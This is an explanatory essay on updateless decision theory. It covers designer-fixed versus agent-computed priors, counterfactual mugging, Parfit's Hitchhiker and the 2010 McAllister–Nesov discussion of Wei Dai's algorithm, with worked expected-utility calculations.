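# Prior probabilities fixed by an agent's designers and probabilities the agent must work out for itself

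## What a prior does, and why designing an agent in advance raises a question

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. In most versions, the agent assigns a probability to each way things might be and a number to each outcome for how good it would be, then takes the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. People seldom worry about where their probabilities come from, because an adult making a decision can draw on decades of experience. An artificial agent starts with no experience, but it still needs probabilities to choose. Its designer, meaning whoever writes its decision procedure, must therefore supply some before the agent has observed anything, and the agent may then act for a long time in circumstances the designer did not foresee.

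### Agents, worlds and updating

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A table that pairs every possible history of inputs with an action describes the agent's behaviour completely. In the chapter's example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, sucks if its square is dirty and moves to the other square if it is clean. Such a table is a policy, a complete plan for what the agent does on each input it might receive. With two available acts, the number of possible policies grows from four for two possible inputs to 1,024 for ten.

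A possible world is one complete way things might be, consistent with what the designer or the agent knew at the start. Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, illustrates the mathematics with a six-sided die, which has six fully specified outcomes. "The die lands even" is a set of three of them. Each world has a probability from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of all the worlds sum to 1. The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true. The prior is the assignment of probabilities before any observations are taken into account.

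Updating replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the standard method, conditionalization, into two steps. The agent sets the probability of every world incompatible with the observation to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1, which preserves the ratios between them. After the agent observes E, the probability of any proposition X is therefore P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E).

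A coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and nobody knows which. One agent starts by giving the two possibilities equal probability, and another starts with odds of nine to one in favour of 40%. Both then see a single toss land heads.

| World | Even prior | After heads | Nine-to-one prior | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% coin, lands heads | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 40% coin, lands tails | 0.30 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
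| 60% coin, lands heads | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 60% coin, lands tails | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Each agent can now take a bet that pays 10 if the coin is the 60% kind and loses 10 if it is not. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the first agent, accepting has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and declining has 0, so it accepts. For the second, accepting has an expected utility of about −7.1, so it declines. Both agents saw the same toss, calculated correctly and value the payoffs in the same way, so they act differently only because they started from different priors.

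### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Both of these agents are updateful, meaning that they observe, update, and judge each act by the new probabilities. An agent could instead choose before the toss, by using the prior to score each of the four available policies. With the even prior, "accept after heads, decline after tails" scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 1. The reverse policy scores −1, and always accepting and always declining both score 0. So the best policy has the agent accept after heads, as the updateful agent did.

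The agreement is no accident. The expected utility of a policy normally splits into one term for each input o:

EU(policy) = Σ P(o) × (expected utility, given o, of the act the policy assigns to o)

The agent can maximize each term separately, because P(o) is a positive constant and doesn't affect which action is best. But the split assumes that what happens in a world depends only on how the agent responds to the input it gets in that world. If the payoff also depends on how the agent would have responded to a different input, or would respond to one it has not yet received, the two methods can lead to different choices.

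Parfit's Hitchhiker is the easiest such case. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at predicting people will take the traveller to town only if the driver expects to be paid on arrival. AlephNeil (2010), replying to a reader in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, assigns 10 to getting to town, subtracts 1 for paying, and assigns 0 to staying in the desert. Once in town, the traveller gets 10 by not paying and 9 by paying, so an agent that judges the act by what it now knows does not pay. Judged from the outset, the policy of paying is worth 9 and the policy of not paying is worth 0, because the driver foresees that the traveller won't pay and leaves them in the desert.

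Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the family of theories on which the agent follows the policy that is best by its original prior, even after it makes observations. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* credits the idea to Wei Dai, while Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* names Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) counts policy selection among the recent insights that might lead to an idealized decision procedure. A commenter under AlephNeil's post summarized the idea as "Choose strategies, not actions." Despite the name, an updateless agent does respond to what it sees, because a policy is a function from inputs to acts, but it doesn't use what it sees to re-score the policies.

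Many people find this hard to accept, and their objection has some merit. The traveller in town knows they are already out of the desert, so paying looks like a pure loss. AlephNeil grants that it seems paradoxical for the right decision to depend on whether one considers it from afar or in the moment. The objection is stronger in counterfactual mugging, where the agent pays for the sake of a world it already knows is not the actual one.

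The designer's main concern is how long the prior keeps influencing the agent. *Intelligent Agents* treats built-in knowledge as little cause for concern, because after enough experience an agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related theorems showing that, under certain conditions, two agents with different priors must be certain that their opinions will merge as shared evidence accumulates, though this may take too long to be much use. An updateless agent gets the same benefit wherever the formula above splits, because its policy there matches the updateful one. If the formula does not split, the original weights stay in the sum however much the agent has seen.

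Suppose we change the hitchhiker example so that the prior gives probability q to a driver who predicts whether the agent will pay, and 1 − q to a kindly driver who takes anyone. Paying is worth 9 with either driver, and leaving without paying is worth 10 × (1 − q) on average, so paying is the better policy only if q is above 0.1. If a designer sets q to 0.05, the agent will plan to leave without paying, and it will be left in the desert if the driver is one who predicts.

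### Why observation cannot supply the prior

An agent can't get its prior from observation, because observation changes probabilities only through conditionalization, which needs a prior to work on. The probability axioms don't help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that they let us derive new probabilities from given ones but don't settle the initial assignment, apart from the trivial cases of 0 and 1.

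Suppose an agent has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and wants the probability that the next one is black. One possible prior divides probability evenly among all complete sequences of black and non-black ravens. Exactly half of the sequences that begin with a hundred black ravens continue with another, so the answer is 1/2. A prior that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap favoured divides probability evenly among the possible numbers of black ravens, then evenly among the arrangements for each number. With this prior, the probability that the next raven is black is 2/3 after one black raven and 101/102 after a hundred. Both priors obey the axioms of probability, but with the first, the ravens an agent has seen never change the probability that the next one is black.

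Experience does, in a sense, favour the second prior, which gave a run of a hundred black ravens a probability of 1/101, while the first gave it less than one in 10^30. But an agent can use that comparison only if it began with some weight on each of the two, and in that case its prior was the weighted mixture.

Part of the confusion comes from people using the word "prior" in two ways. A statistician's prior for a particular study usually rests on earlier experience, and Patrick Suppes, in *Where do Bayesian priors come from*, treats the formation of such priors as a matter for psychology, with an experiment on how people learn them. His account works well for statisticians, but tracing these priors back leads eventually to a first prior that no experience preceded. For an artificial agent, the designer has to supply that first prior.

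Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, which means at least that it must obey the axioms of probability. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom *Testing for Priors* quotes, wanted priors that do not depend on the user's personality, so that the same information always yields the same probabilities. Objective Bayesians usually use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Weisberg arranges the candidate rules along a continuum, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaynes himself was not committed to exactly one permissible set of probabilities for each body of evidence. The difference still matters to a designer. If the objective view is right, the prior can be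 worked out, and it may not matter much whether the designer or the agent does it. On the subjective view, there is no right prior to work out, so somebody has to supply the probabilities, presumably the designer, although an agent could draw a coherent prior at random without breaking any rule.

### Numbers, rules and procedures for revision

"Supplying a prior" can mean several things. Most literally, the designer supplies a table with one probability for each possible world. The two coins need four entries. For anything like a real environment, the table would be too large to write out. A worse problem is that a world with prior probability zero stays at zero, because the rescaling step only multiplies, and a world the designer never thought of has no row in the table.

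*Intelligent Agents* describes comparable mistakes in animals. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest carries on and mimes plugging the entrance with it. A sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will repeat this dozens of times. Each animal acts on an assumption that evolution built in and that no longer holds. The chapter's remedy is an agent that learns. An updateless agent can also follow a policy that involves learning, but the prior still determines which policy it follows.

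A designer can instead supply a rule that generates the probabilities. An agent that follows the principle of maximum entropy, for example, chooses the distribution with the largest value of −Σ p log p among all those consistent with what it knows. Over a finite list of possibilities, with no further information, this gives equal probabilities. A rule is short, and the agent can apply it to worlds that the designer never enumerated. But the rule needs a description of the possibilities as input, and the answer can change with the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube has a side of less than half a foot is 1/2 if one spreads probability evenly over side length, 1/4 if over face area, and 1/8 if over volume. Jaynes responded by looking for an assignment that stays the same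 under every equivalent restatement of the problem, and sometimes there is exactly one. Where there isn't, somebody has to pick the description, and that choice determines the probabilities.

The designer might also supply a procedure for the agent to revise its probabilities later. Ordinary conditionalization doesn't quite count, because it produces new probabilities but leaves the prior unchanged, and an updateless agent keeps using the prior. An agent may also have reason to revise its probabilities when it has observed nothing new. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the odd motion of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory without making a new observation. An agent may also think of a theory it had never considered. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the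 agent preserve the ratios among the old theories' probabilities and add the new theory, so that 1 : 2 becomes 1 : 2 : x. If x is 1, the probability of the first theory falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The proposal doesn't fix x, so the agent again needs a number that neither its observations nor its old probabilities provide.

Leaving everything to the agent doesn't obviously avoid the difficulty. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it computes. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski remarks that an agent built around one would not start with good enough beliefs to recognize the relevant problems and decide what to do about them. The agent can choose a policy at once, relying on whatever the designer put in, or wait for better beliefs and let some of what it learns shape the choice. Which can a designer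 settle before the agent runs: the probabilities, the rule that generates them, or the procedure for revising them?

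## Counterfactual mugging: why a designer would fix the probabilities in advance

Counterfactual mugging gives a designer a strong reason to fix an agent's probabilities in advance, and it makes the loss from getting them wrong easy to calculate.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes Omega, a reliable predictor who never lies. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You can refuse without any further consequences.

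Nesov rules out the easier reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't be paying for the sake of later rounds. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to sign a contract that would cost you $1,000 if you refused, making it cheaper to hand over the $100. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches of reality described by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so you can't justify paying by supposing that another version of you is collecting the prize.

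Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After tails, an updateful agent gives heads a probability of zero, values paying at −$100, and refuses. Omega can predict this, so such an agent gets nothing when the coin lands heads.

Paying can be the better policy even if the coin isn't fair. If h is the chance of heads and every dollar is worth the same, an agent that pays expects to gain h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100. That is positive whenever h is above 100/10,100, or about 1%.

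One of Nesov's readers offered a more ordinary case. A company sells lottery tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets remain, and one of them must be the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Do you owe Bob $100? One reply was that you do, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Other readers pointed out that the comparison is loose. You have a long-term relationship with Bob, and nothing in the story makes your share of a win depend on whether you would have repaid him for a loss, whereas in Nesov's problem that dependence is the only reason to pay.

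### The designer's argument

Paying is easier to defend when somebody else decides beforehand whether the agent will pay. In 2010 Tyrrell McAllister imagined a designer who will receive whatever the agent wins and who knows that Omega might one day toss its coin. If the probability of a toss is m, building an agent that pays adds m × $4,950 to the designer's expected winnings and building one that refuses adds nothing, so the agent that pays is the better choice however small m is.

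McAllister then argues more generally that, because the designer has to write the program now, the function that scores the agent's acts must use the designer's current probabilities. By those probabilities, no program has a higher expected value than one that follows the best policy. If the designer let the agent replace the probabilities later, the agent would refuse to pay on tails, and the designer would lose the chance of the prize.

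The conclusion depends on several premises. The designer and the agent must value the same things, as they do when the designer collects the winnings. Omega's payment must depend only on what the agent does or would do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this kind of condition fairness, and they would count it as unfair to punish an agent for being written in C++ rather than Python. The designer must have no way to get better probabilities before building, and the agent must be able to find the best policy, neither of which is obvious if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Finally, the designer must be able to value each possible world separately and add up the results:

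U = Σ pr(Pᵢ) × uᵢ(Eᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is a possible world, pr(Pᵢ) is its probability, Eᵢ is the way it turns out, and uᵢ gives the value of that outcome. McAllister added this restriction after criticism from Nesov, who also objected that the agent's own decisions partly control the probabilities. Wei Dai's version of UDT allows preferences that can't be split into a separate value for each world, such as a preference for two worlds to turn out alike. The designer of an agent with such preferences may have no separate probabilities to fix.

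McAllister's claim that the size of m doesn't matter also assumes that rewards for refusing don't outweigh what Omega offers. Another reader of Nesov invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the designer gives No-mega a probability of n, refusing has an expected value of n × $10,000, and paying is the better policy only if n is less than 0.495 × m. A designer who thought Omega and No-mega equally likely should build a refuser. One reply was that a being who rewards payers in the same way is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel. That seems reasonable, but the designer has to judge those probabilities before the agent meets anyone. Meeting Omega doesn't settle the question for an updateless agent, which still counts No-mega at probability n when deciding whether to pay.

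A critic could accept all of this and still deny that the agent is right to pay, on the grounds that the designer's profit from binding the agent in advance has no bearing on what an unbound agent should do. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) examines a principle that would support this reply. The principle holds that if a theory of choice has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory.

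Meacham finds the principle in work by the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offering them to Eve. She gains 1/2 from the first piece, 1/4 from the next, and so on, but if she accepts infinitely many, she must leave Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one on offer. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If Eve could bind herself to take only a finite number of pieces, she would keep those pieces and stay in Eden.

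Meacham argues that we should reject the principle. The dispute may not matter much to a designer, who can make the agent pay whichever side is right. A designer can even help in cases where an agent's power to bind itself would not. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Meacham considers a predictor that acts before the agent is born. An agent that considers only what its choices cause will take both boxes, even if it can bind itself, because it can't affect the prediction. A designer who writes the agent's program before the predictor acts can still affect the prediction.

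There is also a practical reason not to build an updateful agent: the designer couldn't count on it to keep its decision procedure. If it expected to meet Omega tomorrow, it would want to rewrite itself today as an agent that pays. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy by the prior never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves rewriting, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, so under this assumption the two are worth the same. Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with the theorem, because a powerful agent couldn't feasibly work out its response to every situation in one large calculation.

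In one variant, the designer doesn't need a probability for the coin. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. An updateful agent refuses and gets nothing, because paying wouldn't affect the prize in its own world. An agent that pays ends up with $9,900 either way, which is a strong case for paying. Nesov's original problem is harder because the payer loses $100 on tails, so whether paying is worthwhile depends on the probability of heads.

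### A designer who is wrong about the coin

Suppose the designer believes the coin is fair, but its true chance of heads is 0.5%. An agent that pays then has an average payoff of 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50.

| True chance of heads | Average result for a payer | Average result for a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$4,950 | $0 |
| 10% | +$910 | $0 |
| 1/101 (about 1%) | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5% | −$49.50 | $0 |
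| 0% | −$100 | $0 |

This doesn't refute McAllister, who claims only that building the payer is the best choice given what the designer knows at the time. The opposite mistake costs far more. A designer who believes the chance of heads is 0.5%, when the coin is fair, builds a refuser and gives up $4,950 on average.

A mistake about the probability costs money only if the designer's probability and the true one lie on opposite sides of 1/101. A designer who says 50% when the truth is 10% loses nothing. If the prize were $101 instead of $10,000, the break-even point would be 100/201, just under 50%, and a much smaller error could change the decision. But a small error would also cost little. For example, if the true probability were 49%, an agent that pays would lose about $1.50 on average.

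### A designer who already knows the result

Now suppose the designer knows, when writing the program, that the coin landed tails. The probability of heads is then zero, an agent that pays is worth −$100, and by McAllister's reasoning the designer should build one that refuses. So two agents could face Omega after the same toss, with the same information, and one would pay and the other refuse because one designer finished work before the toss and the other after it. The argument shows that designers should build in what they believe at the time, and those beliefs already reflect everything they have observed. It doesn't show that paying is right for anyone Omega asks.

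Suppose Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. Every designer has seen a blue sky, so none has ever had reason to expect the prize or to build an agent that pays in this case. Some people would pay anyway, on the grounds that the inhabitants of the green-sky world would otherwise go without $10,000 because of how we would have behaved. But to justify paying with a prior, they need one from before anybody looked at the sky, and no designer has ever held one.

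MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, asks which state of information should supply the probability. An urn holding either a red or a blue marble replaces the coin. Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility if the marble is red and asks you for 1,000 if it is blue, so paying breaks even when the probability of red is exactly 50%. You have studied the urn for years, and your estimate has risen and fallen. A prediction market you didn't know about has also been tracking the question. Omega now tells you that the marble is blue, and you must choose which of these estimates to use in deciding whether to pay.

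One reader suggested doing the best you can with all the information available, but that information now includes the colour of the marble. Under McAllister's argument, an artificial agent should use its designer's estimate from when the program was written. If the designer thought red was 60% likely, paying is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = 200. If the estimate was 40%, paying is worth −200. A person has no comparable starting date, so the argument doesn't answer MBlume's question for people.

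### When updating and not updating agree

In most decisions, the designer gives nothing up by fixing the prior, because the expected utility of a policy splits into one term for each input. To derive that split, let p(w) be the prior probability of a world w, let o(w) be the input that the agent receives in that world, and let u(w, a) be the value of the world if the agent does a there. If the outcome in each world depends only on what the agent does in that world, the expected utility of a policy π is

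EU(π) = Σ_w p(w) × u(w, π(o(w)))

Now group the worlds by input. In every world where the agent receives the input o, it performs the same act, π(o). The prior probability of each of these worlds is P(o) × p(w | o), so

EU(π) = Σ_o P(o) × [Σ_w p(w | o) × u(w, π(o))]

The sum in brackets is the expected utility an updateful agent would calculate for the act after observing o. Ties aside, the best policy and the updateful agent can therefore choose differently only on inputs with zero prior probability, where the choice doesn't affect the score.

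Counterfactual mugging violates the assumption behind the first equation because the agent receives Omega's request only on tails, but the value of the heads world depends on its response to that request. If x is 1 for an agent that pays and 0 for one that refuses, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10,000x − 0.5 × 100x, but an agent that updates on tails drops the first term.

Demski and colleagues give two conditions for an updateless agent to act updatefully after an input. First, the agent's response must have a negligible effect on the expected utility of the branches with other inputs. Second, it must have a negligible effect on the probabilities of the branches. Counterfactual mugging violates the first condition. Parfit's Hitchhiker violates the second, because a traveller who would not pay never reaches town.

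Holding a bad prior fixed can do additional harm only where worlds are linked. Where they aren't linked, a bad prior can still lead to bad choices, as with the two agents who bet differently after seeing the same toss, but an updateful agent with that prior would make the same mistakes.

An agent that starts out preferring the policy of paying in counterfactual mugging must give up one of two properties, which economists call dynamic consistency and consequentialism. As Galanis defines them, dynamic consistency ensures that the plan that was best at the outset remains best at every later stage, and consequentialism means that an agent's preferences after an observation don't depend on its past actions, on payoffs it has missed, or on events that didn't happen. In ordinary problems an agent can have both, and *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) proves results connecting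 dynamic consistency with expected utility and Bayesian updating. In counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent gives up consequentialism, because it sticks to its plan for the sake of a prize in an event that didn't happen. The updateful agent ignores that event and abandons the plan, so it gives up dynamic consistency.

The links between worlds also determine whether evidence can correct a designer's mistake about the coin. In a variant by Demski and colleagues, Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses first. Omega asks for $10 and offers $100, so paying breaks even when the chance of winning is 1/11. (They have Omega ask on heads, but here heads remains the winning side.)

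Suppose Omega bases the prize on what the agent would do after seeing those same demonstration tosses. The agent should then use the tosses to estimate the coin's bias, and pay only if the estimated chance of heads is above 1/11. After n tails and no heads, it estimates that chance as 1/(n + 2), so after ten tails the estimate is 1/12 and the agent refuses to pay.

Omega could instead award the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, averaged over every run of tosses the demonstration might have shown. A policy of paying after a particular run o then adds P(o) × 0.5 × $100 to the expected prize and costs at most P(o) × $10. The agent should therefore pay after every run, even a run of a thousand tails.

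So a designer can fix the prior without fixing the agent's estimate of the coin's bias. The designer who was certain that the 0.5% coin was fair could have spread the probability over many possible biases. With that prior, the agent could have learned to refuse to pay if Omega's prize depended on what the agent would do after the same evidence, though with Nesov's stakes this would take a run of a hundred tails. If the prize depended on the agent's behaviour across all possible evidence, no run of tosses would make refusing the better policy.

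### What the paying agent could be thinking

The designer's motives are clear, but it is harder to imagine how the agent reasons when it hands over $100 knowing it will get nothing back. McAllister offers three accounts. In the most extreme, the agent treats all possible worlds as equally real and sees itself as acting in all of them at once. It tries to get the highest total payoff across these worlds, weighting each by its probability at the time the agent was designed. McAllister thought, but was not sure, that Wei Dai held roughly this view.

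On a more moderate account, the agent believes that only one world is actual but still cares about the merely possible ones as much as it did at the start. After it pays, it is glad that Omega gave it $10,000 in some possible world.

McAllister was most interested in the account that makes the agent a deontologist, which judges acts by whether they are right and not by their consequences. This agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its own act there is right. The right act is the one that scores highest on the function the designer built in. The probabilities in that function no longer express the agent's beliefs. The agent can be certain that the coin landed tails and still use 0.5 to work out what is right, much as a person might keep a promise that no longer benefits anyone.

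If Omega asks for utility instead of money, the result is odd. McAllister concludes that this agent could not give any up, because doing the right thing already brings it all the utility it could hope for. One reader complained that this makes the decision correct by definition, and the complaint seems fair. If the built-in function defines utility, the agent can't lose utility by following it, even though the designer who hoped to collect the winnings still loses $100.

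A more general objection is that people can describe any algorithm as doing what is right. A program that adds one to its input does the right thing if the right output is one more than the input, and an agent that always takes the first option does the right thing if the first option is always right. Calling the agent a deontologist therefore doesn't distinguish updateless agents from updateful ones or tell a designer which function to build in.

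McAllister replied that the account was meant to help people make sense of the agent's behaviour, not to guide design. In this it resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we understand a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. McAllister found it easier to imagine an agent with strange principles than one that cares no more about the actual world than about merely possible ones. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the agent with no reason of its own for using these probabilities, since it would have followed different ones just as readily if the designer had built them in.

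## The 2010 dispute over where an updateless agent's probabilities come from

McAllister's argument for fixing an agent's probabilities in advance deals only with the designer's estimates. When he published it in June 2010, Nesov objected in the comments that an updateless agent also uses probabilities it works out as it runs, and that these depend on what it decides. Each misread something during the exchange, understandably, because probabilities can enter Wei Dai's original algorithm in two places.

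### Wei Dai's algorithm

Wei Dai set out the algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision procedure, S. S has its own source code and an input X, a bit string recording all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string Y, and choosing Y requires working out what would follow from returning it instead of another string.

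Some consequences are easy to trace. Any program that runs S on the input X will receive Y. A program might also contain different code that always gives the same answer as S, and then the choice of Y determines that code's output too. Omega's prediction could work this way. Wei Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S, so an act's effects on the world are effects on how that program runs.

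Nobody knows which program corresponds to our universe, so the designer gives the agent a list of world programs, ⟨P₁, P₂, …⟩. The designer also supplies a utility function U, which assigns a number to each combination of execution histories ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, where E₁ is one way P₁ might run, E₂ is one way P₂ might run, and so on. The last component is a subroutine that Wei Dai calls mathematical intuition. For each output Y that the agent considers, this subroutine forms a probability distribution P_Y over the combinations of histories. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of

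Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

Wei Dai described maximizing expected utility here as a placeholder until somebody finds the right way to deal with mathematical uncertainty. The post doesn't explain how mathematical intuition produces its estimates.

Counterfactual mugging shows where the probabilities enter the calculation. The agent starts with $100, and U is half its final balance if the coin lands tails plus half its final balance if it lands heads. (Omega asks for the money on tails here, though Wei Dai's version has it ask on heads.) On tails, the agent ends with nothing if it pays and $100 if it refuses. On heads, its balance depends on Omega's prediction, so the agent must use its mathematical intuition to reason about Omega's prediction program. Let a be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent pays, and b the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent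 refuses.

EU(pay) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000b) = 100 + 5,000b

Paying is better if a exceeds b by more than 0.01. With a perfect predictor, a is 1 and b is 0, so paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, as before. The designer wrote both halves into U, but the agent has to estimate a and b for itself. If it finds no connection between its own output and Omega's prediction, it sets a equal to b and keeps the $100.

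The algorithm has no updating step. An agent that receives input X may notice that some of its world programs never run it on X and don't otherwise depend on its answer. It can ignore those programs when comparing outputs, but it doesn't set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

Wei Dai's second example shows how an updateless agent can act as if it had updated. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. A number n determines the order of the draws, and the agent wants the highest average score over all 10! values of n. Its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. The agent deduces the 4/9, which its designer never wrote down, from the way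 the program runs, and gets the same answer as an agent that conditionalizes.

### Choosing a whole policy

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the algorithm with a function M in place of P_Y. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs run according to the combination E if the agent returns Y on receiving X. The agent picks the Y that maximizes

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

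The formalism places few requirements on M. For each input and output, M's values must be non-negative and sum to 1. McAllister believed that Wei Dai generally gave M full access to the source code of the world programs, but noted that the formalism doesn't require this. M only needs to know enough about the programs to estimate how they would run.

Wei Dai now calls this version UDT1. It chooses a response to one input at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen a different amount had the coin landed the other way up. Suppose M gives probability r to the agent choosing $10 on the other side. Then choosing $10 is worth 10r dollars on average and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − r),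 so the agent chooses $10 whenever r is above 2/3. If M gives the same r above 2/3 whichever side is showing, the agent chooses $10 in both cases. M's estimate is then correct, but the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

The revised version, UDT1.1, compares complete policies. M now takes a policy f, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs run according to E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy with the highest value of

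EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

When an input X arrives, UDT1.1 returns whatever the policy it has chosen assigns to X. It can do the whole calculation before receiving any input. In the example there are four policies. Always choosing $20 is worth 20, always choosing $10 is worth 10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so UDT1.1 takes the $20. The agent no longer has to guess what it would do in other situations, because the policy specifies that, but M still has to estimate what everything else would do, including Omega.

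In the comments, McAllister pointed out that if there are infinitely many policies, an agent can't score each one, and there may be no best one. Nesov replied that the algorithm defines what makes a decision optimal and isn't meant as a procedure for computing it. That seems right, but a designer who has the formula still has to decide how the agent will approximate it.

### "Seemed to who?"

In *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010), McAllister wrote that an updateless agent cares about all possible worlds according to how probable they seemed when somebody wrote its source code. Nesov began his first comment with "Seemed to who?" and then asked about the probabilities that the agent's decisions control.

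McAllister easily answered the first question by saying that the worlds seemed that probable to the agent's designers. He had more trouble with the second. He first said that the built-in probabilities were P_Y, and then that they were the mathematical intuition that produces P_Y. After rereading Wei Dai's post, he identified them with the entries E₁, E₂ and so on, which are execution histories, not probabilities. He finally concluded, "very tentatively", that they were part of the utility function. Nesov mistook McAllister's P for a world program and told him he was "very very wrong" to say that the agent's decisions don't control it. Nesov later apologized for this and a couple of other misreadings.

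Nesov was right that the designer's opinion of the possible worlds can't be P_Y, because mathematical intuition produces a separate P_Y for each output the agent considers. McAllister responded by adding a footnote with the restriction mentioned earlier, that U must be the sum of pr(Pᵢ) × uᵢ(Eᵢ) over all the worlds. If we substitute this into the formula for UDT1.1 and change the order of the sums, we get

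EU(f) = Σᵢ pr(Pᵢ) × [Σ_E M(f, E) × uᵢ(Eᵢ)]

The designer's probabilities stand outside the brackets and do not depend on f. The agent's estimates are inside, and they do. Wei Dai had already mentioned this case in 2009, noting that if what you want in one world program is independent of what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each can represent your preferences. (Wei Dai had also suggested that such probabilities might measure how much one cares about each world.)

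A preference for two worlds to turn out alike violates McAllister's restriction. Suppose each of two world programs can run in way a or way b, and the agent values the result at 10 if both run the same way and 0 otherwise. If U were a sum of separate terms for each program, U(a, a) + U(b, b) would equal U(a, b) + U(b, a), because both totals contain each program's value for a and for b once. But the first total is 20 and the second is 0, so no choice of pr(P₁) and pr(P₂) can represent this agent's preferences. The designer still has to write U, and the agent still needs M.

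Nesov agreed with McAllister's description once the footnote was in place. He added that a UDT agent's different world programs represent uncertainty about what it will observe and where in the world it is. Logical uncertainty, he said, is represented by different execution histories of one program, since the code already determines how the program runs. He thought separate probabilities for worlds made sense only when there was essentially no "where am I?" uncertainty.

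The formalism leaves open where the line between the two sets of probabilities should fall. Nesov mentioned that a designer can replace a list of programs with a single program that takes an extra number as a parameter, and can rely partly on mathematical intuition to rank the possibilities. For the coin in counterfactual mugging, the designer could list a heads program and a tails program, each with a weight of 0.5, or write one large program that calculates how the coin lands along with everything else. With the single program, the 0.5 has to come from mathematical intuition, and the designer can't be sure that it will. So a designer who wants to fix a probability has to express the uncertainty as weights on separate worlds.

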